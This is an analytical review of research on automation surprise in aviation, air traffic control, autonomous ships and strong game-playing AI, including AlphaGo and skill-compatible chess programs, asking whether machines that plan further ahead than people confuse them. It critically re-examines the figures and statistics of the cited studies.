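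Two categories relate more closely to foresight. In 23 per cent of the accidents, the automation used a different control strategy from the one the pilot would have used. This category could include strategies based on a longer forecast, but it also covers any other difference in method. In 27 per cent of the accidents and 30 per cent of the major incidents, displays showed only the current state and did not help pilots estimate what would come next. This second category concerns the pilots' foresight, which a better display might improve even if the machine planned no further ahead.

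Some secondary accounts misreport these figures. Avi-Go's online article *Automation Surprise* lists automation surprise as a factor in 23 per cent of accidents and 45 per cent of incidents. The 23 per cent is the share with different control strategies, and the 45 per cent is the share of major incidents in which automation did not work well under unusual conditions.

The working group also used observers' notes from normal flights. Crews who called out and checked every mode change, as their procedures required, could still become confused. Crews who avoided confusion anticipated what a mode would do, using more knowledge and fuller briefings than the procedures required.

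### How often surprises happen

Accident investigators see only the surprises that end badly. To find out about ordinary ones, de Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise* (2017) and estimated that each has about three surprises a year. Fewer than 10 per cent led to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong altitude or speed, and a pilot would have a surprise serious enough to report only once every one to three years. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight control modes and during duty periods of more than eight hours.

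The typical respondent flew 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is about one every 110 flights. A survey of 145 Brazilian airline pilots found a similar rate for mode confusion alone, about two occurrences a year. These happened mostly in the final stages of flight, and less experienced pilots were more likely to have them. Avi-Go credits this survey to Joris Field, but Field's work on cockpit surprise is a different study, based on interviews.

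The Dutch figures depend on memory and on who chose to take part. Pilots who had recently had a memorable surprise may have been keener to answer, which would make the estimated rate too high. Pilots were also asked to think of the last time they had wondered aloud what the automation was doing, or how it had ended up in its current mode. The second prompt directs their attention to modes, so someone puzzled by a manoeuvre made unusually early might not think to mention it.

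One pilot described a mild surprise. If the crew programs a new approach while the aircraft is already flying one, the autopilot may turn back towards the point where the new approach begins. The pilot understood why this happens but was still surprised for a fraction of a second.

### Complacency or sensemaking

*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) used answers from the same questionnaire to compare two explanations. One, proposed by Parasuraman and Manzey, is that operators become complacent. When a system works well for a long time, people trust it too much and check it less, and so lose track of what it is doing. Under this explanation, preventing surprises would require operators to become less prone to complacency.

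Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) give the rival explanation in *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*. They interviewed 20 pilots, most of them instructors or examiners, and collected 48 cases of surprise. In their model, people understand events through a "frame", a working explanation that tells them what to expect and where to look for information. A surprise occurs when an observation does not fit the frame. The pilot then has to question the frame, add to it or find a new one. Attentive pilots can be surprised too, because no pilot fully understands every system in a modern airliner. Rankin and colleagues recommend practice in building and changing frames.

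De Boer and Dekker compared the models on three points and concluded that sensemaking fitted better on all of them. Each comparison has weaknesses.

De Boer and Dekker interpret the complacency model as predicting that a surprise should reduce trust considerably. Of 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59 per cent reported no change in trust, and only 9 per cent marked a loss above the middle of the scale. This counts against a strong version of the model. But the model predicts only that one contradiction *may* reduce trust a great deal, and 41 per cent of the pilots did report some loss. Also, a pilot who realizes that he typed the wrong number has no reason to trust the computer less. De Boer and Dekker's statistical test shows that the pilots did not choose the six possible answers equally often, but neither model predicts that they would.

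They argued that the complacency model implies that a complacent pilot will need an alarm or a colleague to point out the problem. But 89 per cent of 176 pilots said they had noticed it themselves, while 7 per cent had learned of it from an alerting system and 5 per cent from the other pilot. These figures are limited because pilots can only report surprises that they eventually discovered.

The gap between 89 and 5 per cent is suspicious. Airliners have two pilots. If both have the wrong expectation and one points out the problem, the other should remember a surprise that a colleague noticed. Over many flights, the two answers should then be about equally common. The gap could arise because often only one pilot is surprised, because both notice at once, or because people remember their own discoveries better. De Boer and Dekker considered this last kind of bias but thought it somewhat far-fetched.

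Pilots could choose several causes for the same surprise, and gave 315 for the 180 events. They chose "system malfunction" most often, for 63 per cent of events. De Boer and Dekker reasoned that certified aircraft systems rarely break down, so most of these pilots must have seen a working system do something they did not understand.

That may often be true, but the reliability of aircraft does not prove it, because surprises are also rare, at about one in 110 flights. Observers whose notes the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group used recorded aircraft malfunctions as a threat on 20 per cent of normal flights. Many of those malfunctions presumably did not involve the autopilot, but faults are common enough that some pilots may have meant literally what they said. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that finding out would require further research into individual events.

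The paper also compares percentages calculated in different ways. Pilots mentioned too much trust or complacency 38 times, which the paper reports as 12 per cent, the share of the 315 causes. As a share of the 180 events, it is 21 per cent. The paper gives 24 per cent for wrong manual input and 19 per cent for lack of knowledge, without stating the base. These appear to be shares of events, because the total in the chart of causes exceeds 100 per cent, according to its caption. Measured as shares of events, overtrust was slightly more common than lack of knowledge, and the ranking no longer supports the sensemaking model.

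A separate question about surprises in general gives that model a little more support. Pilots rated lack of knowledge at 3.1 and overtrust at 2.9 on a six-point scale of frequency. The survey shows that most surprises are minor and that pilots usually keep trusting the system afterwards, but it does not establish why the surprises happen. Both explanations can be true, since a pilot with a wrong frame may check less often because he trusts the system.

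### Which surprises pilots can explain

Mauro and colleagues tested pilots' understanding more directly. They used written descriptions of five events in which a working autopilot did something unexpected. They gave three of these to each of 202 airline pilots and asked what could have caused each event. They could use 178 of the questionnaires.

| Event | Explanation | Pilots who gave only correct explanations |
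|---|---|---|
| The aircraft overshoots the radio beam leading to the runway | It approached the beam at too sharp an angle, too close in or too fast | 83% |
| It keeps climbing after the pilot selects a lower altitude | It had already begun altitude capture and was not responding to new inputs | 49% |
| It does not turn when told to just after take-off | Below a certain height, it keeps to the runway's direction | 48% |
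| It does not follow a change of runway | The change left a gap in the stored route, so it held its last heading | 29% |
| It misses a height limit during a programmed descent | The computer's descent depended on its position, speed and height, through calculations the crew could not see | 21% |

The paper's summary gives the range as 19 to 86 per cent, but these appear to be numbers of pilots (19 of 89 for the descent and 86 of 178 for the take-off).

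Pilots did best on the event in which someone flying by hand would also overshoot the beam, after approaching it too fast and at too sharp an angle. Altitude capture and the delayed turn have no manual equivalent, so pilots had to remember a rule built into the autopilot. The runway change and the descent required them to know how the computer stores and uses data. Flight experience made no measurable difference to their scores, although the captains averaged almost 11,000 hours.

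This is some evidence that people understand automation better when it behaves as they would. But with only five events, the result could also reflect other differences, such as how much information the cockpit displays or how often pilots meet each situation. The study also tested whether pilots could explain events afterwards, and a pilot who can explain a missed turn on paper may still not expect it in flight.

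### Surprises that involve looking ahead

Of the nine surprises described individually here, whether in the simulator, in service or on paper, five came from hidden rules or modes, or from wrong or misinterpreted inputs. These were the accidents at Nagoya and Cali, the Dutch pilot's turn back to the start of an approach, the delayed turn after take-off and the runway change. A sixth, the overshot radio beam, came mainly from the limit on how sharply an aircraft can turn.

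The other three involved a calculation about the aircraft's future path. Two were cases of altitude capture, one in Palmer's study and one in the questionnaire by Mauro and colleagues. The calculation for altitude capture normally covers less than a minute, and the surprise came from how the autopilot treated a new input after changing mode.

The programmed descent is the closest to Porathe's example. The computer works out in advance whether the aircraft can meet a height limit further along the route, but it does not always warn the crew when the aircraft cannot. The crew lack the computer's figures, but they are planning for the same point on the route, so they are looking just as far ahead. In none of the nine cases did a machine surprise people with a correct action because it had looked further ahead than they had.

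The surveys cannot add to this count. Judging by their results, De Boer and Dekker's list of causes did not include a machine planning further ahead, and the US working group's category for different strategies does not separate longer plans from other differences in strategy.

Finding no such case in aviation is only weak evidence against Porathe's argument. Airliners mostly follow routes and altitudes that their crews have entered, so their automation has little opportunity to turn unexpectedly for traffic that is still hours away. If such a turn did avoid a conflict, there would be no accident to investigate. The studies also leave out bystanders, since pilots answered questions only about their own aircraft.

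### What seafarers worry about

In a recent study, Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology analysed written answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships, who may have to share the water with autonomous ships. They identified twelve concerns and needs, which Norwegian SciTech News listed in March 2026 in *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships*.

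Most of the seafarers' comments are about keeping control when equipment fails. They wanted reliable automation, backup systems, a way to override the machine and enough people on board to deal with an emergency. They asked who would do the maintenance and who would evacuate the passengers. They also wanted usable systems, better training, and automation to be introduced gradually under independent scrutiny. Aalberg was surprised by how many worried about their own skills. One respondent thought crews were becoming lazy because they expected an alarm for everything, which is close to Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency.

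None of the twelve concerns is that an autonomous ship might turn too early or for reasons nobody nearby can see. Seafarers might still find such turns hard to understand. The study collected opinions about automation, not reports of encounters, and few respondents are likely to have met a ship that plans hours ahead. The researchers also used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups answers by words that tend to occur together, so a worry that only a handful of people mentioned would probably not have formed its own group.

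One published comment does concern the behaviour of another ship. In waves of more than four metres, a seafarer did not want to meet an autonomous vessel that "does not use the 'bad weather route' like we do". The respondent expects other ships to follow a local custom and fears that software will not account for it. This supports Porathe's recommendation of humanlike behaviour, but for a different reason. Crews who choose the bad weather route are planning for the sea ahead, so a ship that surprised them by staying on its usual track might be planning less far ahead than they are.

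## Simulator experiments with air traffic controllers and ship navigators

In a simulator, researchers can decide what the machine does, put several people through the same situation and change one thing at a time. European researchers have used simulators to test whether air traffic controllers accept a computer's decision more readily when it matches their own. The experiments with ship navigators are more varied. Some put people in charge of an automated ship, and others put them on a ship that meets one.

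### Advice copied from a controller's own work

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart. When two aircraft are going to pass too close, which controllers call a conflict, several solutions usually work. The controller can turn either aircraft left or right, change its speed, or send it higher or lower. Controllers develop their own habits for solving conflicts, and may reject sound advice from a computer that solves them differently.

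Strategic conformance is the match between a machine's solution and the way a particular person would solve the problem. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes how researchers from Delft University of Technology and their partners tested it in a European project called MUFASA. Sixteen experienced air traffic controllers first worked by hand in a simulation, where each met the same conflict four times without knowing it. In a second simulation, the researchers used recordings of the first to offer each controller advice. The advice was either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's, which was different but safe and workable. The controllers thought a computer had produced all the advice, but the experiment used no conflict-solving software.

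*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reported that controllers accepted the matching advice more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster. They still rejected 61 of the 256 matching solutions (23.8 per cent), according to *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's web page about the follow-up project.

One possible reason is that controllers do not always solve the same conflict the same way. Suppose a controller has two methods, uses one of them 86 per cent of the time, and rejects any advice that differs from the method they have in mind at that moment. The chance that an old solution differs from the present choice is then 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or about 24 per cent, which is almost exactly the observed rejection rate. If controllers accept some solutions that differ from their present choice, they would have to be less consistent than this to reject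 as many.

### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

Westin, Borst and Hilburn, the same team, looked for the reason in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. They studied 14 Swedish controllers, five experienced and nine just starting on-the-job training. All 14 first solved a conflict between two aircraft crossing at a right angle at the same height. They did this by hand four times, with other traffic scenarios in between to disguise the repetition.

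The controllers looked more consistent in some comparisons than in others. Eleven of the 14 had a regular preference, seven for turning an aircraft behind the other one and four for turning it in front. The remaining three did each twice. But only six regularly acted on the same aircraft, and only three regularly turned that aircraft to the right.

Eleven out of 14 is weaker evidence of consistency than it sounds, because a controller failed this test only by splitting their four decisions evenly. Someone tossing a coin would avoid an even split 62.5 per cent of the time, so about nine of 14 coin-tossers would pass. Ten of the controllers solved the conflict the same way all four times by at least one of the team's four definitions, which is somewhat better evidence, although having four definitions also made a chance match more likely.

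The controllers' stated preferences were a poor guide to what they did. Seven regularly sent aircraft A behind aircraft B. When the researchers later asked how they would prefer to solve the conflict, nobody chose that arrangement, and four chose the reverse. An aid designed from these answers to match the controllers' solutions would have suggested different ones.

Another, simpler explanation for some of the rejections is that the controller may never have used the solution offered. TU Delft describes all 256 matching solutions as replays of the controllers' own work, but Westin and colleagues say that some were averages of the solutions a controller had used.

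To test whether people are biased against machines, the researchers told the five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from another controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, so either the source or the match could make little difference to acceptance. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human advice 19 per cent more similar to their own way of working, although the solutions were identical. Two respondents said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

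The nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 matching solutions (77.8 per cent) and 12 of 18 from a colleague (66.7 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016), which also describes a trial with nine trainees, reports the same result. This is weak evidence against matching, because the trial was far too small. The researchers would have needed about 250 pieces of advice of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of that size, even if every answer had been independent of the others.

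Westin and colleagues suggest giving controllers advice that matches their own solutions mainly when a system is new. Once controllers trust the system, it could gradually offer different solutions. The experiments did not test this, because each controller used the aid for only an hour and a half.

### Matching and explaining, tested separately

A later project, MAHALO, studied whether a machine should match controllers or explain itself to them. A chart in *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) shows that a machine can do one without the other. It may do something strange for reasons the controller understands, or do the right thing for reasons the controller cannot see.

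The project's publications give different numbers of controllers. Cocchioni and colleagues report 36 in one place and 35 in another. Westin, Borst and colleagues report 34 in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, and analysed results from 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they supervised an automated system that advised them on two of the same conflicts, one with aircraft crossing at 68 degrees and one at 134 degrees. The system gave three kinds of advice. Personal advice followed the controller's own habits, and group advice followed the pooled solutions of many controllers. Optimised advice used no human examples. It came from a program that learned by trial and error to keep aircraft apart with little detour and could adjust how far ahead it acted.

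The researchers varied the explanation separately. The simplest display showed only a line for the new heading. A second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and a third also showed, in text, how far apart the aircraft would pass.

| Country and crossing angle | Advice that controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | Optimised, compared with personal and group |
| Italy, 134° | No significant overall difference |
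| Sweden, 68° | Personal and optimised, compared with group |
| Sweden, 134° | Personal and group, compared with optimised |

In the first Italian result, controllers preferred the computer's solution to their own. This seems to count against matching advice to each controller, but the personal advice may not have reflected their habits well. The researchers had only six examples of how each controller solved a given conflict, too few to train a program, so they looked for patterns instead. With the simplest display, the Italian controllers rated the optimised advice as more similar to their own solution than the personal advice was.

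Passing distance seems to have mattered more than the type of advice. The researchers compared controllers who usually left about as much space as the optimised advice did with controllers whose habits differed more from it. The first group generally responded better, and ten of the 11 significant differences between the groups were in that direction. Seven measures, three displays, two conflicts and two countries gave 84 possible comparisons, about four of which would come out significant by chance.

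Better explanations did not improve responses overall, and if anything, responses tended to be worse. Westin and colleagues suggest that a fuller display made it easier for controllers to see that the computer was aiming for a distance they did not want. That effect is reasonable, because people should reject advice more often when they can see what is wrong with it. Similarly, displaying a ship's plan may make its actions easier to understand without making people more willing to accept them.

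Cocchioni and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the benefits were greatest when advice matched the controller and came with little explanation. The mixed results in the table give this conclusion only limited support. They more cautiously recommend that software look for the best solution, adjust it to the controller's preferences where feasible, and explain any solution that goes against those preferences.

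The timing of the advice also varied, but only as a side effect. In Italy, the optimised advice appeared 20 seconds into a run, earlier than most of the personal advice, and controllers liked it in one of the two conflicts. In Sweden, it appeared after 96 to 114 seconds, later than most of the personal advice, and controllers disliked it in one of the two conflicts. These results give no evidence that people object to early action. However, the optimised advice in Italy also aimed for a much smaller passing distance than in Sweden, so the effect of timing can't be isolated. Each conflict unfolded within about five minutes of simulated flight, compared with hours in Porathe's example.

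### "Humanlike" and "like me" are different targets

Both kinds of advice in MUFASA came from trained controllers, so the experiment did not test whether people prefer human solutions to a machine's. A colleague's solution is already humanlike by Porathe's standard, yet controllers accepted it less often than their own.

MAHALO comes closer to testing the case for humanlike behaviour, because it compared group advice, which reflected what controllers generally do, with optimised advice, which did not use human examples. Controllers agreed more with the optimised advice in two of the four cases and more with the group advice in one, so reflecting what controllers generally do gave the advice no reliable advantage.

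An air traffic control aid can learn the habits of the one controller using it. An autonomous ship can hardly match individuals in this way, because officers on several other ships may be watching it at the same time and it can make only one turn. If one officer would pass ahead of a fishing boat and another would pass behind it, the ship's choice will differ from that of at least one of them.

Automation may only need to match people on the broad choice. When Westin compared solutions across the experiments, controllers were fairly consistent about whether to turn an aircraft in front of another or behind it, but not about the direction or size of the turn. When a conflict favoured one solution, most controllers chose the same overall arrangement. Similarly, the collision regulations for ships specify who gives way but not the exact size of the turn.

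These experiments measured whether controllers accepted advice, not whether it surprised them. A controller can dislike a colleague's solution despite expecting it, or accept one that comes as a surprise. The controllers also saw each piece of advice before it was carried out and could change it, whereas an officer on a nearby ship sees the turn only once it has begun.

### Meeting a ship that has no crew

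Navigators may treat an autonomous ship differently even before it does anything unusual. In *Decision-Making While Interacting With Unmanned Vessels*, Conceição, Sousa and colleagues (2023) showed 110 people in Portugal six ship encounters on a computer screen and asked how they would manoeuvre. Seventy-three were naval academy students, and most of the others were in the navy. The researchers randomly labelled the other ship as crewed, crewless or unknown, and stated the relevant collision rule before each encounter so that knowledge of the rules would not affect the answers.

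In a second test, 33 people steered through similar encounters in a simulator game. They tended to pass closer to crewed ships than to crewless or unknown ones, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. If each person saw one version of each encounter, only about 11 people met each type of ship in each encounter, which is very few for measuring a difference in distance.

Only the label changed, so the experiment did not test the effect of early manoeuvres. But if the tendency is real, other crews would give an autonomous ship more room even if it steered exactly as a good officer would, so its software could not rely on them to react as they would to a crewed ship.

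*Navigator Responses to Safety Challenges in Autonomous Maritime Systems*, Baldvinsson's 2025 master's thesis, describes a smaller experiment in Tromsø on what navigators do when another ship behaves unexpectedly. Baldvinsson put seven experienced navigators in a simulator, tracked their eye movements and interviewed them afterwards. All seven thought the other ship was breaking the rules, and most had little trust in it. Their manoeuvres varied between scenarios. The time they spent looking at the controls and instruments correlated with how long they manoeuvred and how close the ships came.

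Navigators who reported more effort spent less time manoeuvring, with a correlation of −0.54 (p = 0.045). That p-value corresponds to about 14 measurements, so the analysis probably counted two runs by each of the seven navigators as if they came from different people. With only seven independent measurements, the p-value would be about 0.2, and chance could easily explain the correlation.

The thesis's abstract describes the ship as departing from established norms and does not mention early action. A turn made hours before any risk of collision does not necessarily break a rule, so an officer who finds it odd would have less reason to distrust the ship.

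### Working with a machine that proposes manoeuvres

Wärtsilä, a marine technology company, has developed a decision aid that suggests changes of course or speed to avoid collisions. Nineteen Swedish navigators, seven of them fourth-year students, tried it in a simulator. They steered through encounters between three ships, with and without the aid, and then discussed it in groups.

The navigators liked the aid best when its advice matched their own plan. One called it a "buddy" and another compared it to a co-pilot. They tended to dismiss the aid if its advice conflicted with their plan early in an encounter, and some thought it could be dangerous. They were more tolerant of later differences if the early advice had matched. This fits the idea of giving people advice that matches their own plans while a system is new. However, the evidence comes from group interviews, and none of the 19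 navigators had a negative attitude to such aids beforehand.

The researchers set the aid to offer suggestions when the closest approach was about 20 to 24 minutes away, and did not compare earlier suggestions with later ones. The navigators most valued a function that played the encounter forward to show how a manoeuvre would turn out. They complained that the aid did not account for how a turn would affect other ships nearby. Some wanted it to include other ships' intended routes, which researchers have tested in a separate simulator study.

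Supervising a machine can be harder than taking its advice. In a Norwegian experiment, seven deck officers each supervised an automated container ship through eight encounters taken from real traffic at a ferry crossing, for 56 runs in total. A chart showed the ship's planned manoeuvre one or two minutes before it began, and the officer had to decide whether to take over. Experts had judged beforehand that the officer should take over in half the runs.

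One officer took over in seven of the eight encounters, and another in only two. All seven officers correctly took over in one encounter, but five took over needlessly in another. There, a ferry gave way to a cruise ship when the rules required the ferry to hold its course, so a human crew's behaviour may have caused some of the confusion. Two of those five officers brought their ship too close to another ship without realizing it.

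Officers who said they understood the machine's reasoning were no better than the others at deciding when to take over. The chart showed what the ship would do but not why, and the officers' confidence in their interpretation was a poor indicator of whether it was right.

The warnings always came one to two minutes before each manoeuvre, because the researchers expected earlier ones to be less accurate. Several officers who took over unnecessarily said they had wanted to carry out the manoeuvre as soon as possible, so for them the machine was acting too late.

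### Turning earlier or later than expected

In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance*, Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) varied when an autonomous ship turned. They showed 26 seafarers, from junior officers to captains and pilots, a bulk carrier meeting a container ship approaching from the bulk carrier's starboard side. The seafarers believed that software was steering the bulk carrier, but an experienced operator was secretly steering it according to a script.

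The collision regulations required the bulk carrier to give way. In the first part of the experiment, it turned at the usual time, once to starboard, as the rules favour, and once to port. In the second part, it turned to starboard both times, once early and once at the last feasible moment. After each run, the seafarers rated their trust on a seven-point scale for five stages of the encounter.

Seafarers' average trust in the ship stayed near the middle of the scale, between 3.6 and 3.9. Trust fell when the ship began to avoid the other one, then partly recovered. Seafarers trusted the ship more when it turned to starboard than when it turned to port (p < 0.001).

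The effect of timing is much less clear. Song and colleagues conclude that acting too early or too late reduced trust. Their analysis found a significant difference among the four kinds of run, but the only pair they report as significantly different is the starboard and port turns at the usual time. They don't report a significant difference between the early turn and any other run.

The order of the runs is another problem, because everyone saw the turns at the usual time before the early and late ones. The researchers swapped the order of the runs within each part, but kept the two parts in the same order. Before the seafarers saw an early turn, they had already watched the ship avoid two collisions, once by turning the wrong way. Any change in trust could come from that experience as well as from the timing.

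A statistical model that the researchers built partly from the same ratings suggests a small effect at most. In the model, the starboard turn at the usual time has the highest chance of high trust (28 per cent) while the ship is avoiding the other vessel, and the early turn has the highest chance of medium trust (60 per cent). Song and colleagues list the early starboard turn among the favourable options.

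Seafarers in the experiment also rated how predictable the ship was by normal maritime practice, how closely it behaved like a well-trained human operator, and how dependable it was. The three ratings tended to rise and fall together. This fits Porathe's view that humanlike behaviour is easier to predict, but seafarers who liked a manoeuvre may have rated it highly on everything. The paper does not report whether the early turn scored lower on predictability or humanlike behaviour.

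It also does not say how many minutes or miles counted as "early". The bulk carrier turned because of a single ship approaching from the side, and the two were closing at about 16 knots. Even if the bulk carrier had turned when the other ship was 12 miles away, the distance to which radar must be able to track ships, they would have been only 45 minutes from meeting. The seafarers might have thought such a turn too early, but they could have worked out the reason for it.

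### What a short simulation can measure

Simulators are good at isolating a cause. The MUFASA team could offer two controllers the same solution and know that it matched only one's habits, which nobody could arrange with real aircraft. A study of just 26 people can show a large, immediate effect, such as the preference for turning to starboard, but smaller effects are easily lost among the differences between individuals.

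People also know that they are in an experiment. Each MAHALO run contained one planned conflict, so the controllers had reason to expect one. An officer on a real night watch may see nothing unusual for hours, and could miss a turn that a participant expecting something to happen would notice at once. Participants also face no real danger. Song and colleagues found little connection between how safe their seafarers felt and their trust as the encounter went on, and suspect that the seafarers took the ship's safety for granted.

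The Delft experiment took about half an hour per person, too short to find out whether officers get used to an autonomous ship they meet every week. They might learn to expect its early turns, or stop paying attention to them. According to Norwegian SciTech News, letting seafarers try automated systems might ease some of their concerns, but that would not necessarily make them better at predicting what a ship will do.

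A simulator could test Porathe's example without running for three hours by starting shortly before the autonomous ship turns. The participant would be on the bridge of another vessel. In one version, the ship would turn to avoid a conflict three hours away. In another, it would make the same turn to avoid a boat that the participant can see. Before and after the turn, the researchers would ask what the ship was going to do next. To separate the effect of the ship's longer foresight from that of its better information, they would also give some participants the positions and courses of all the distant ships and see whether they could work out the reason for the turn.

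## Experiments in games: strong AI players with weaker partners

In games, researchers can count how many moves ahead a program searches and measure how well it plays. In chess, they can also rule out unequal information as a cause of surprise, because both players see the whole board. In Porathe's example, the ship's computer may have data on distant traffic that a nearby officer cannot see.

### How far people plan ahead

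Comparing a machine's horizon with a person's requires a value for h, the number of steps the person looks ahead. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) estimated h in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, using a game that is simpler than chess but still rewards planning. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins.

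Nobody can observe planning directly, so the researchers built a program that plays like a person and adjusted it to fit each person's moves. The program scores a position by counting certain patterns of pieces. It then explores a tree of possible continuations, always extending the line that looks best for both sides so far, and drops low-scoring branches. It also misses patterns at random, as a distracted person might. The planning depth is the length of the best line in the tree, counting both players' moves. Thirty observers who tried to tell the program's play from a person's were right only 55.4 per cent of the time.

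The planning depths that best fit people's play were between four and six moves. When 30 people played five sessions against computer opponents, their depth rose by about a quarter of a move from each session to the next, or one move in all. Among 1,000 users of a phone version, it rose by a similar amount over 100 games. The study's "experts" had played about a hundred games, which is far less experience than a ship's officer has at sea.

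Deeper planning explains only part of the laboratory players' improvement. They gained 90 points on the Elo scale, a standard measure of playing strength. In the model, planning accounts for 36 of those points and overlooking fewer patterns accounts for 46. Even someone who looks far enough ahead may fail to foresee a machine's move because they missed something already visible.

The estimated increase in planning depth is more reliable than the estimated depth itself. Van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of four to six moves is higher than what players report and what earlier studies found. Their program plans the first few moves firmly and the later ones loosely. It often keeps searching after its choice is settled, and the estimates fall if it stops sooner.

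Planning depth also depends on the time available. Players planned about 0.6 of a move deeper with 20 seconds per move than with five, but they also overlooked more patterns and played no better. An officer may likewise look further ahead on a quiet watch than in a crowded strait, so software that relied on a single value of h would often be wrong.

### Move 37

In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. At move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone in a largely open part of the board, away from the group it had been building. One commentator thought it was a mistake. Lee left the room, and when he returned he spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that AlphaGo won that game and won the match four games to one.

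According to Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose the move. For an observer who expected the program to play like a person, that is a surprisal of 13.3 bits. If the program had been expected to pick at random from the 325 or so empty points, the surprisal would have been only 8.3 bits. Experienced players had learned to rule the move out, so they would have thought it less likely than it would be under random play.

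The surprise may have had little to do with looking further ahead. Google DeepMind, AlphaGo's developer, describes a system that combines a search with two neural networks, one that proposes moves and one that predicts the winner from a given position. Six weeks before the match, Fortune (2016) reported that, according to DeepMind researcher David Silver, AlphaGo thought a few moves ahead and relied on what it had learned from previous games. Sylvie Delacroix's *Can computers surprise us?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2021) says the move was significant because it challenged strategic assumptions that Go experts shared. These accounts suggest that AlphaGo judged positions differently from the experts. A person who searched just as deeply but kept the usual assumptions could still have rejected the move.

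Fan Hui, the European champion, had spent five months playing against AlphaGo and advising its developers. He too found the move odd at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it fitted with the stones already on the board. His experience with the program may have helped, but this is a single case.

Strong play does not require an explicit search. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) describes a program by Ruoss and colleagues that reached grandmaster level in chess without searching through future moves. It also describes work by Jenner and colleagues, who examined the neural network of a leading chess program and found information about the best move two turns ahead. A program with no search can therefore do something like planning inside its network, so its settings may not reveal how far ahead it looks.

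### A strong chess program with a weak partner

Moves that puzzle an opponent can help a player win. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a strong chess program has to share its side of the board with a weak player. Chess commentators call a move that only a computer would play an "engine move", and people who copy one from a program often cannot find the right way to continue.

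The strong player was Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers limited Leela's search to 1,500 positions per move, which still left it stronger than any human. The weak player was Maia, which had learned from tens of millions of online games to predict the move a person of a given level would make. Maia does not search ahead. Most of the tests used a version that imitates players at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site.

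Teams of one strong and one weak player played each other in two formats. In "stochastic tag team", a coin toss before each move decides which partner makes it, and the partners cannot confer. In "hand and brain", the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses which knight to move and where.

One team always had Leela as its strong partner. For the other, the researchers built three programs that allow for a weak partner:

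- The tree agent searches ahead using Maia's own judgement of moves and positions, so it mostly examines lines that a weak player might follow.
- The expector agent uses copies of the other players. In tag team, it simulates the next two half-moves, one by each side, for all four possible results of the coin tosses. It then picks the move with the best average chance of winning.
- The attuned agent is Leela after further training on games between teams of Leela and Maia.

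An invented example shows why the averaging matters. Suppose one move gives an 80 per cent chance of winning if the strong partner makes the team's next move, but 40 per cent if the weak partner does. A second move gives 70 per cent with the strong partner and 66 per cent with the weak one. A program that assumes it will make every move itself picks the first. Averaged over the coin toss, the first move gives a 60 per cent chance and the second 68 per cent, so the expector picks the second.

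The table shows each program's share of the points, with a draw counting as half a win. In the last row, a second Maia replaces the strong partner.

| Strong partner | Tag team, against Leela's team | Hand and brain, against Leela's team | Ordinary chess, alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% (tag-team version) |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
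| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three partner-aware programs beat Leela's team in both formats, although Leela beat each of them easily in ordinary chess.

### Why Leela was a poor partner

Hamade and colleagues argue that a strong move can leave a weaker successor with a good next move that it cannot find. They measured how much each move reduced its team's chance of winning. In tag team, the expector played slightly worse than Leela, losing an average of 1.37 percentage points per move compared with 1.16 for Leela, a difference of 0.21. But the Maia on the expector's team lost 3.37 points per move, 0.84 less than the 4.21 lost by the Maia on Leela's team.

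The expector may have gained that advantage either by leaving its partner easier positions or by setting traps for the Maia on the other team. The researchers tested two modified versions. One looked a single half-move ahead, so it could only set traps, and its team took 62.5 per cent of the points. The other was designed only to help its partner, and its team took 57 per cent. Helping the partner therefore produced the smaller gain, but only that gain is relevant to a ship meant to manoeuvre in ways its neighbours can cope with.

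Maia, in the bottom row of the table, was the most humanlike of the strong partners and did worst by far, because it played badly. This is evidence against simply copying people, although an autonomous ship would presumably copy a competent navigator, not one at the 20th percentile. Still, the successful programs accounted for how people play without always playing that way.

The experiment does not isolate look-ahead, so the expector's success does not show that a shorter look-ahead makes a better partner. The expector judged the positions at the end of its two half-moves with a small Leela search of 300 positions, so it looked further than two half-moves. It also had a model of Maia, which Leela lacked. The tree agent is more informative because it had the same search limit as Leela, 1,500 positions, and its team still won in both formats. Leela apparently erred by planning as if a player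 of its own strength would make all the later moves.

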